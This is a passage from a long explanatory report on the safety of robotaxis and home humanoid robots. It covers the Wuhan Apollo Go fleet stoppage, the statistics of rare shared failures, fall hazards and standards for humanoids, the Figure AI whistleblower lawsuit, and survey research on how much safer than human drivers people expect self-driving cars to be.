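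The official explanation was a suspected "system failure". Two more detailed explanations have circulated, but the authorities have not publicly confirmed either. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a technology commentary by 数智研究社, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as Baidu had programmed them to do. *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a NOWnews article relaying reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so that the engineers could collect data.

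Losing the connection would point to a weakness in the design, because the cars could not operate safely enough without it. An order from engineers would point to bad management, because a few employees could have stopped dozens of occupied taxis without anyone checking the command first. Under either explanation, the cars stopped in their lanes instead of somewhere safer. Lu's car eventually pulled over by itself, which suggests that its sensors and steering still worked, but this is one passenger's account of one car.

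A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings, and investigators were due to finish by the end of May. Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had repaired by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew that its cars might stop like this or had failed to check.

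Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the stoppage. Early in April, central government departments summoned eight self-driving companies and told them to inspect their own systems. Bloomberg then reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for an unknown period. Companies could not add cars or enter new cities, even if they had nothing to do with the stoppage. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

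In August, Apollo Go cars returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan but stayed off the busiest central streets. By then, officials had finished drafting a compulsory national standard that would require a car that loses its connection or remote assistance to handle the situation with its onboard system. The rule would directly address a stoppage caused by a lost connection, but it would help less with one caused by a mistaken order, unless the car could also refuse to stop in a dangerous place.

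### Why a small pilot misses this

Baidu's cars had driven more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver by the time of the stoppage. That distance is good evidence about faults that affect cars individually, but a shared fault has only one chance to occur each day, however many cars are on the road. In the invented example, a 100-day pilot has a 9.5 per cent chance of encountering the shared fault, whether it uses 20 cars or 1,000. By the 3/*r* rule, a company would need 3,000 days without such a stoppage, more than eight years, to be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than once in 1,000 days. Operating in ten cities would give the fleet ten times as many chances to encounter a local power cut, but no more chances to reveal a fault in a central computer serving all ten.

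Even a pilot program that encountered the fault might not cause much alarm, because the same tow crews could clear twenty stopped cars in an hour.

San Francisco also illustrates how some failures appear only above a certain fleet size. Suppose that during a blackout each moving car requests help twice an hour, and that ten remote staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. A fleet of 500 cars would send 1,000 requests an hour and rarely have to wait. A fleet of 800 cars running the same software would initially send 1,600, so a queue would build up. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the queue would level off at about 200 cars, each stuck in traffic for about ten minutes.

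In this example the company could avoid the queue by having 14 staff on duty, running no more than 600 cars, or halving the number of requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests, which is the cheapest remedy but works only for the kinds of emergency its engineers anticipated. Spare staff can help with problems nobody predicted, but paying them to sit idle on most days uses up some of the savings from removing the driver.

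### Rehearsing the worst day

A company could find such limits before a disaster by sending its remote staff a simulated flood of requests from 800 cars, on top of their normal work, and measuring how long the answers take. It could also cut the data connection to a few dozen cars on a closed track and see whether they pull over or stop in their lanes. A rehearsal on real streets, with safety drivers on board, would add the traffic jams that slow tow crews. The changes Waymo lists in its filing do not include a full-scale rehearsal.

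After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations. Both also wanted companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. They spoke to Reuters for *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), which the Cyprus Mail carried.

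A limit on fleet size makes most sense if it depends on a test result. A regulator could, for example, allow as many cars as the company has shown it can clear from the streets within an hour, and raise the limit after a better test. A fixed limit would be simpler, but it would give the company no reason to get better at clearing its cars.

Backup staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they are useless if an earthquake also takes down the mobile network. They need to work in a different building from the main team, with a separate power supply, or one local failure could stop both teams from working. A car that can find a safe place to stop without human help is better protection, as long as hundreds of cars do not all stop on the same street.

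If the report about Baidu's engineers is correct, Baidu could have limited the damage in Wuhan by letting any new command reach only five cars until someone had checked what those five did. A company still needs a way to take its whole fleet off the road quickly, as Waymo did in the November storm, but that command should make the cars park.

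## Humanoid robots sold before a safety standard exists

A robotaxi that loses power stops and stays upright, but a standing humanoid robot falls over, because it keeps its balance only by constantly adjusting its joints. Companies began taking orders for humanoid home robots in 2025. The first international safety standard for robots that can fall is due in 2028, and it will cover industrial machines.

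### What the robots can do alone

The American company 1X opened orders for its NEO robot on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Customers ordered the whole first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days, according to 1X (2026). In April 2026 the company was sending robots from its new Californian factory to its own laboratory and to internal tests in homes, and it planned to start delivering to customers later that year.

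NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body under a knitted suit. For its first owners, it can do only basic chores alone and is blocked from cooking, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For an unfamiliar job, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and moves it with a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled it throughout, so the trial was little evidence of how well the software does housework.

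A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60 to 70 per cent, which could refer to tasks or to time. If it means time, a robot that works two hours a day and is controlled by a person for 35 per cent of that time would need 21 hours of an employee's time a month. At $25 an hour, that would cost $525, more than the subscription brings in. 1X therefore has a financial reason to hand work over to the software quickly. The human-controlled sessions also provide training data from real homes, which vary far more than factories do, so 1X's customers help to develop the product much as Tesla's do.

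Figure AI, a Californian company, put its Figure 03 into homes for early testing in late 2025. The robot has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that detect a force of three grams. Ngo (2025) noted in *Engineer says he was fired* that it was not yet on sale to consumers that November. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a much cheaper humanoid, the R1, for $4,900. Unitree's machines often appear at public events. One was among the humanoids that delivered snacks, shook hands and danced at a Chicago convention centre in June 2026.

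Tesla has mostly kept its Optimus humanoid robots inside the company. It has said the programme is focused "primarily on learning and data collection", and planned to place robots outside its own factories by late 2026. When Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in October 2024, human operators remotely controlled part of the robots' behaviour. Elon Musk, whose pay award includes a goal of delivering one million robots, did not mention the remote control on stage.

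### Why an emergency stop can cause an injury

Factories traditionally keep industrial robots behind fences and cut the power if anyone comes too close. This works because the robots are bolted to the floor. Collaborative robots work without a fence by moving slowly or limiting their force. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the human body. A newer approach uses sensors to slow a fast arm when a person approaches. Mantis Robotics (2026) obtained safety certification for such an arm, which can reach 90 cm and move at up to 10 metres per second.

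Cutting the power to a standing humanoid robot can be dangerous. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report. In that report, Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, warned that such a robot could fall on and crush the person who had switched it off.

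By a rough calculation, a 1.7-metre robot that falls like a rigid pole from a five-degree lean reaches the floor in a little over a second, and its head lands at about 16 mph. A real robot with limp joints would crumple instead, which might soften the blow but would make it harder to dodge. Weight doesn't affect the speed, but it does affect the energy, so a 90 kg robot hits with three times the energy of a 30 kg one. NEO's low weight is therefore a safety advantage, though 30 kg falling on a toddler could still cause a serious injury.

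A standing humanoid that malfunctions should often sit or kneel before switching off its motors, so that it doesn't fall. But this requires power and a working balance controller, either of which may have failed. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, a humanoid lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and thrashed about until staff pinned it down to switch it off, according to a column in Mint. Cutting the power at once would have been safe in that case because the robot had already fallen. The column argues that every home robot needs a physical switch that cuts power to its motors without relying on a network. That seems right as a last resort, but a standing robot should first have a chance to sit.

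Even without falling, a robot with limbs strong enough to carry shopping can injure someone. Engineers can limit a motor's speed and force in hardware or in simple, separate software, so that the limits hold whatever the main software does. Tight limits make the robot less useful and do not prevent all harm, since a robot that moves gently can still spill boiling water.

A robot's learned controller, like a car's, may behave unpredictably in situations missing from its training data, and a home with children and half-hidden toys produces many such situations. Erikk Cass of iMerit argues that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving companies in building systems to learn from failures, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. iMerit supplies training data and would profit if humanoid makers tried to catch up, but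 Cass is right that a polished demonstration under ideal conditions is almost no evidence about rare situations.

Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, has responded by limiting its robots' reliance on learning. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robots did not rely fully on AI because the company could not let such a heavy machine act on a wrong answer.

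### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, has made the most detailed public claims about danger inside a humanoid robot company. He sued Figure AI on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure AI calls his allegations "falsehoods" and says it will discredit them in court.

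Gruendel joined in autumn 2024. He alleges that he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. He says the only other person responsible for workers' safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Early in 2025 the chief executive, Brett Adcock, asked him what it would take to put the robots into homes. Gruendel says that he wrote a plan, and that Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version.

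In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02, the model before the Figure 03, could hit. According to the complaint, quoted at length in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot hit with twenty times the force of the pain threshold. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door.

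If his account is accurate, the tests show what the motors could do, but not how often a robot would hit anyone. Many useful machines can fracture a skull, and Figure AI could reasonably answer that its software kept normal movements far slower and that the Figure 03 has padding. The refrigerator incident therefore matters more, because it suggests that a malfunction could cause a violent movement nobody had commanded.

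Gruendel also alleges that Figure AI weakened its safeguards. He says the company dropped a plan to certify the emergency stop (Kalil, 2025, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*) and that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, had one safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. Landymore writes in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that weekly safety meetings became fortnightly, then monthly and finally quarterly as Adcock grew less available.

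Gruendel's most serious claim about money is that Edelberg "gutted" a safety plan that Gruendel had presented to two prospective investors. According to the complaint, the plan had helped persuade them to invest. Ngo writes that the change came in the month the funding round closed. The round valued Figure AI at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024. Gruendel says he warned his managers that the change could look fraudulent.

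Figure AI fired Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a "change in business direction", but its spokesperson later blamed "poor performance". The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the $10,000 raise and praise he says he received in late July. However, Gruendel had publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" a month earlier, in a LinkedIn post about its battery.

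A jury could find that Figure AI dismissed the plaintiff unlawfully without deciding whether its robots are safe. There should be records of the impact data, the refrigerator incident and both versions of the safety plan, and they would be much more reliable evidence of what the company knew than either side's account. If the records support the plaintiff, Figure AI knew about a serious hazard while it was preparing to put its robots in homes. The company had not filed its response when Kalil described the complaint, and no ruling or settlement appears to have become public since.

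### A kicked child and a dancing robot

Two filmed accidents brought humanoid safety to a wider audience in 2026. A robot kicked a small child in the chest during a performance in China, and another danced out of control at a restaurant in California.

Neither accident is good evidence about household robots with learned behavior, because the published accounts do not establish what was controlling the machines. A show robot often follows a fixed sequence of movements, so it will kick at the same moment whether or not a child is standing there, though a learned controller may keep it balanced as it kicks. If a person was controlling the robot remotely, a poor view or a delayed signal could have caused the accident.

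The right safeguard depends on what caused the kick. If the robot was following a scripted dance, a barrier around the stage would have protected spectators without any change to its software. If a person was controlling it remotely, the operator would have needed a good view and a connection that fails safely. If learned software selected the kick, engineers would have to find out what it had detected and whether it would select the same movement again. NEO has coloured lights in place of ears that show when a person is controlling it, so witnesses could at least tell whether an operator was involved.

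In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, the journalist Ulanoff (2026) wants to keep these robots away from people until they are 100 per cent safe. No machine could meet that standard. But keeping spectators out of reach during a dance would have been easy, so the organisers had little excuse for letting a small child get that close.

### The standard due in 2028

In May 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots, which must keep adjusting their balance and may fall if the power fails. It covers four-legged and balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids, because the experts could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. More than 120 people from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드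 안전기준 만든다*.

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that the standard will set requirements for reducing the danger from falls, behaving predictably and yielding on physical contact. The details could still change. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Boston Dynamics, Agility and Figure AI are helping to write the standard. These companies know the machines best, but they also have an interest in a standard that their own designs can meet.

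Several older standards apply in the meantime.

| Standard | What it covers | Main gap for home humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Written mainly for arms in factories |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact between people and collaborative robots | Does not deal with a robot that falls |
| ISO 13849-1 | Reliability of safety controls on machinery | Hard to apply to learned software |
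| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Not written around two-legged balance |
| ISO 25785-1, due 2028 | Industrial robots that can fall | Does not cover homes |

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from a to e. The Mantis arm has grade d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers usually establish this rate by analysing parts whose failure rates they know, such as switches and circuits. A learned model that decides whether a person is nearby has no comparable failure rate, because it can miss someone even when it works as built.

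Foley & Lardner's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can’t Ignore with Humanoid Robots* explains that American employers must keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. That duty does not protect a family at home. The lawyer writing on Mondaq finds no coherent American framework for home humanoids, though an injured person can still sue over a faulty design or an inadequate warning.

China is setting standards faster. Its market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids in October 2026, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft government plan calls for at least 100 by 2028, including some on safety. But the government also wants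 humanoids in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. Chinese companies are therefore under official pressure to deploy robots well before most of the standards exist.

### Agility's attempt to remove the fence

In May 2025 Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said the humanoid industry was "silent with regards to safety", according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). Agility's own robots were then working behind barriers. In September 2026 the company unveiled the Digit 5, which it built to work near people without barriers. The robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, then stops or sits down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports.

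A robot can avoid falling by sitting down, but this takes time. If the robot needs 1.5 seconds to sit and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must detect the person at least 2.4 metres away to be seated when they arrive. This is practical in a warehouse aisle, but in a small kitchen the robot would have to sit down almost every time somebody came in. A home robot needs to work within arm's reach of people, so it probably has to be light and weak enough that a fall or a blow does little harm. Wheels would remove much of the risk of falling, but they would prevent the robot from using stairs.

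Agility says it must start in industry to reach the home, which gives it time to learn among trained workers. It still has reasons to hurry. In 2025 the company had about $1.8 million in revenue and an operating loss of $140 million, and it plans to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion. One of its executives said that customers cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

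Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours in nine customers' facilities. Even if none of them had a dangerous failure in that time, the 3/*r* rule would rule out only rates above about one failure per 22,000 hours. Showing a rate below one per million hours from experience alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure. The earlier models also worked behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how a robot behaves beside people.

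### Why nobody can compare a home robot with a person

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is only mildly reassuring because it comes from the companies themselves, and Gruendel alleges that one of them had no system for recording incidents. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes to NHTSA. For consumer products, American law requires companies to report dangerous defects, but if a robot punches a refrigerator and doesn't hit its owner, the incident may never appear in any public record.

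A count of injuries would also need a measure of exposure, like miles driven for cars. Hours spent within reach of a person would be a better measure than total hours of operation, because a robot folding laundry in an empty house endangers nobody. The robot's sensors could record those hours. Companies would also have to separate the hours under remote control from those in which the software acted alone, because a good safety record could otherwise be due mainly to the human operators.

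It is unclear whose safety record a home robot's should be compared with. A robotaxi replaces a human driver, and police have counted drivers' crashes for decades. NEO mostly replaces its owner, who rarely injures anyone else while doing housework but may fall while carrying a laundry basket downstairs. A fair comparison would credit the robot with the injuries it prevents and give separate results for children and visitors, who bear some of the new risk but get little of the benefit.

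Home robots could produce the missing evidence quickly. A fleet of 10,000 NEOs, each working two hours a day, would operate for 7.3 million hours in a year. If they caused no serious injury in that time, and 1X did not change the software much, the fleet's true rate would very probably be below three serious injuries a year.

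## How safe people want machines to be, and whom they blame

A driverless car's safety can be compared with that of human drivers, but a home robot has no obvious human safety record for comparison. In surveys by psychologists in several countries, most respondents said a driverless car would have to be far safer than the average driver before they would ride in it or accept the deaths it causes.

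### The safety level at which people would ride

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, 1,745 of whom answered the key questions. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the two companies measured how safely each human driver drove. Both groups then set a slider to the lowest level of safety they would accept for a ride, from 0 (the average driver's crash rate) to 100 (no crashes).

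Only 11 per cent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver, the level at which Kalra and Groves would allow the cars to be sold. At 75 and 90 per cent safer, respondents were more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car. At 50 per cent the difference could have been due to chance, and at 10 per cent slightly more people accepted the car than the human driver. Shariff and his co-authors suspect that a few enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car almost regardless of how safe it was. In their second survey, of 896 people, 19 would accept a self-driving car that ranked among the worst drivers in the country, while one would accept a human driver that bad.

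A third study, of 1,925 people recruited online, better shows how large the difference is. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of American drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent. So they would have turned down an average human driver too, but their standard for the self-driving car was 11 percentile points higher. The researchers recruited them in May 2018, two months after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and her death may have widened the gap.

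### Losing confidence after a mistake

Shariff and colleagues attribute the 11 points to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and traced it to how people react to seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

In one of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

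In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, which had 2,367 participants altogether, the model was more accurate than the people. But participants who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their example is a driver who shrugs off his own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same error.

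The experiment resembles some people's experience of robotaxis more than others'. Nobody can predict a student's career precisely, so participants who watched the model saw it err repeatedly. A regular robotaxi passenger mostly sees uneventful trips, while someone who knows robotaxis only from crash videos is much closer to the position of those participants.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the earlier result if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes. It may also matter that people can ignore advice, whereas a passenger in a driverless car has handed over control. Dietvorst et al.'s follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect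 algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A button that lets passengers stop a robotaxi might reassure them for the same reason, whether or not it makes the ride safer.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff and colleagues also asked the American respondents what percentage of crashes would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. This is the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above most others.

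A driver who gives that answer believes that he crashes at 34 per cent of the average rate. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, Americans have one reported crash every 526,000 miles, so he expects to drive about 1.5 million miles between crashes. A car that is 10 per cent safer than average would crash every 585,000 miles, making it 2.6 times as dangerous as he thinks he is. Even a car with half the average crash rate would seem to him about 1.5 times as dangerous as his own driving. He would expect a car to make him safer only if it cut the average crash rate by more than 66 per cent. The American insurers' institute put Waymo's reduction in police-reportable crashes at 68 per cent, just above that threshold.

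This reasoning applies to people who would otherwise drive themselves. Passengers who would otherwise take a taxi should compare the self-driving car with the taxi driver, whatever they think of their own driving.

Most drivers could be right to think they are safer than average, if safety is measured by average crash rate. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers who cause 100 crashes a year, an average of 0.1 each. If 900 careful drivers cause 45 of the crashes and 100 dangerous drivers cause the other 55, then nine drivers in ten cause 0.05 crashes a year each, half the average. A self-driving car 10 per cent safer than average would cause 0.09 crashes a year, nearly twice as many as a careful driver.

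| Invented example: who switches to the car | Crashes a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| All 1,000 drivers | 90 |
| Only the 900 careful drivers | 136 |
| Only the 100 dangerous drivers | 54 |

A careful driver who refused this car would be making the right choice for himself and for everyone else. The car would do the most good by replacing dangerous drivers, so a company that wants to save lives early should try to reach people who have been drinking or can barely stay awake. Shariff and colleagues make a similar point about the few drivers who admit to being worse than average, though these may not be the most dangerous drivers.

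The second survey shows more clearly that people overrate their driving, because respondents ranked themselves against other drivers. Half put themselves in the safest 24 per cent, so more than half of those people must be wrong.

It is less clear whether this overconfidence causes the high demands. People who rated themselves highly did set stricter standards for the car. In the first survey, respondents who thought themselves more than 75 per cent safer than average had less than a quarter of other respondents' odds of accepting a car at that level of safety. But both questions used the same kind of slider, so some people may have tended to choose high numbers on both.

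The third study tested the causal claim. The researchers told half the participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. These participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others, and they became less demanding of human drivers. Their standard for self-driving cars hardly changed. A campaign to convince people that they drive badly would therefore probably not make them much more willing to ride in a robotaxi.

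Worrying about other people's driving doesn't seem to increase support for AI drivers much either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a representative American survey from 2024, in which 49 per cent of respondents said that drivers in their area had become less safe over five years. Those who worried most about local driving were slightly more favourable to AI as a driver, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out. A single survey cannot establish that the worry caused either attitude.

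### Four to five times as safe

Shariff and his co-authors asked people to name a standard, but Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, inferred one from a survey of 499 people in China. Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and said whether various levels of risk were acceptable, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people.

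For each kind of vehicle, the researchers plotted the share of people who accepted a risk against how common the risk was, and fitted a curve. They used the curves to find the death rate that half of the participants would accept from human drivers and the rate that half would accept from machines. The ratio of these rates shows how much stricter the standard is for machines, although no participant compared the two directly.

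In *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview about the study, the researchers warned that a single survey was "not conclusive". Liu, Wang and Vincent then repeated the study with 549 people in South Korea for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
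| Rate that half accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate that half accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The participants thus implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means eliminating 75 to 80 per cent of deaths. Averaged over a range of acceptance levels, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries in China was only 2.4, so participants there were much less strict about injuries than about deaths. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies the Chinese ratio to the world's road death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 and gets an acceptable rate of about three to five per 100,000.

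Liu, Wang and Vincent also tested the ratio by telling Korean students about a taxi that was as safe as the average driver. The students rated their willingness to ride in it at 6.1 out of 10 if a human drove and 4.6 if it drove itself. A further 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. They found its risk just as acceptable as the first group had found the human driver's, and they were almost as willing to ride in it, though they still felt more fear. This fits a ratio of five but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have done just as well.

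In these experiments, lower trust in the machine accounted for people's lower acceptance of its risk, while fear did not. Participants had read that the car was as safe as an average driver, but they seem to have doubted it. If so, people hold machines to a stricter standard partly because they don't fully believe the safety claims.

### Blame when a person and a machine both fail

People who demand more of a machine before they ride in it do not always blame it more after a crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, human or machine, one driving and the other monitoring. In some versions, the monitor wrongly took over when the other was driving well. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with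 no reliable difference between humans and machines.

In other versions, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, as happened in Tempe. Both were at fault, but participants blamed the human more in either role. They rated each driver's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could have blamed both fully.

| Crashes where both drivers err | Participants | Extra points of blame for the human |
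|---|---|---|
| Short description, all combinations of drivers | 786 | 17 |
| Short description, compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17 |
| A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 4 |
| Imitation newspaper article | 375 | 11 |
| Imitation newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 3 |

The last result deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest and most representative sample. In that sample, the gap shrinks to three points out of 100, which would hardly matter in practice. The gap is still probably real, since it runs in the same direction in 82 per cent of the demographic groups.

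Whether the machine had a human partner made a larger difference. Participants gave a fully automated car an average of 76 points of blame for hitting the pedestrian. The car got 60 when it was the main driver with a human monitor, and 49 when it monitored a human driver. A company can therefore expect less blame if somebody sits behind the wheel, even somebody who fails to prevent the crash. That gives it a reason to keep selling software as driver assistance when the human contributes little to safety.

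Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly in such cases and put too little pressure on them to improve their cars, so they would rather have government set the standards. The Uber case fits that worry, because prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The *Benavides* verdict fits it only partly, because the jury put most of the blame on the driver but still awarded heavy damages against Tesla. A real jury hears weeks of evidence about what a company knew, which a short description cannot reproduce.

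People may blame even those who are not expected to drive. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed on an ordinary journey. Twenty-one chose the crew, even though the crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals and might be treating a patient. Eight chose the driving system or its maker, and five chose the fire department. The sample is tiny, and the respondents may have been expressing a professional sense of duty more than a view about machines. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also cite Li and colleagues, who found that people hold manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle causes a crash than when a human driver does.

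### Whether a stricter standard is a mistake

The main argument against a stricter standard is that people die while they wait for machines to meet it. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, feared that overreaction to the first crashes would scare off customers and lead to stifling rules. They advised politicians to educate the public about the real risks and, if they had to act, to use "fear placebos", which are cheap, visible gestures that calm people without slowing the technology. Such gestures are appropriate only if the fear is unfounded, but the Tempe crash came six months after the paper was published, and the NTSB's findings about Uber's programme justified a good deal of fear. By 2021 the same researchers were also warning that releasing cars too early could create lasting reluctance to adopt them.

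Some of the public's strictness looks like a mistake. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect us. People preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing to one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly double the total risk to avoid the small chance that the vaccine would harm them. If companies advertise driverless cars mainly as a way to save lives, the public may see each death as a betrayal of this kind and become less forgiving.

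One better reason for a stricter standard is that pedestrians and cyclists bear the risk without having chosen it. On its own this proves little, since they never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, and a safer machine reduces the risk already imposed on them. They may also disagree with those who object on their behalf. Rafe and Das cite a study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

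The argument becomes stronger if the machines change who dies. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year, of whom 40 are drunk or reckless drivers who kill themselves and 60 did nothing wrong. Driverless cars replace them all and kill 90 people, none of whom did anything wrong. Total deaths fall by ten, but the risk to careful people rises by half. To avoid increasing that risk, the cars would have to be at least 40 per cent safer than human drivers. A drunk driver's life counts too, so someone who cares only about the total will still prefer 90 deaths to 100. Even if careful people must not face more risk, this example supports a standard of 40 per cent, well short of the 75 to 80 per cent implied in China and South Korea.

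Uncertainty about a car's true crash rate can justify a larger safety margin. Suppose a new company claims a certain crash rate, and a passenger thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the true rate is ten times as high. She should then expect a rate of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4 times the claimed one, so the company would have to claim that its car is four times as safe as a human driver for her to believe that it is equally safe. This is close to the ratio that the Asian participants implied, and it fits the finding that distrust explains why they accepted less risk. The margin should shrink as evidence accumulates. A fourfold margin would be reasonable for a company with a few million driverless miles but excessive for Waymo's injury rate after 271 million.

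People may also want a higher standard because a machine cannot go to prison or feel remorse, so a death may leave nobody to hold responsible. But participants in the blame experiments blamed the car and the company behind it about equally, which suggests that they had no trouble finding someone to blame. A company can also pay compensation that few drivers could afford, and can correct the fault in every car. The problem is that companies may escape the consequences, as Cruise did when its fines were a small fraction of its losses. Making companies pay more would address this directly, whereas a stricter safety threshold would leave the families of the remaining victims no better off.

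It seems defensible to demand that new driverless cars be several times as safe as human drivers when judged on their makers' evidence. But these reasons don't come close to justifying the death rate that half of the Chinese participants would accept from self-driving cars, which is 376 times lower than China's actual traffic death rate.

### What people say and what they ride in

The same participants were almost as unrealistic about human drivers. Half of the Chinese participants would accept only 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human driving, about one-ninetieth of the actual rate, and the Korean figure was about one-eighth of the actual rate. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite research going back to 1978 in which people said the risk from motor vehicles would have to be five to eight times lower to be acceptable. People have kept driving anyway, putting up with more risk than they call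 acceptable because they need to get to work.

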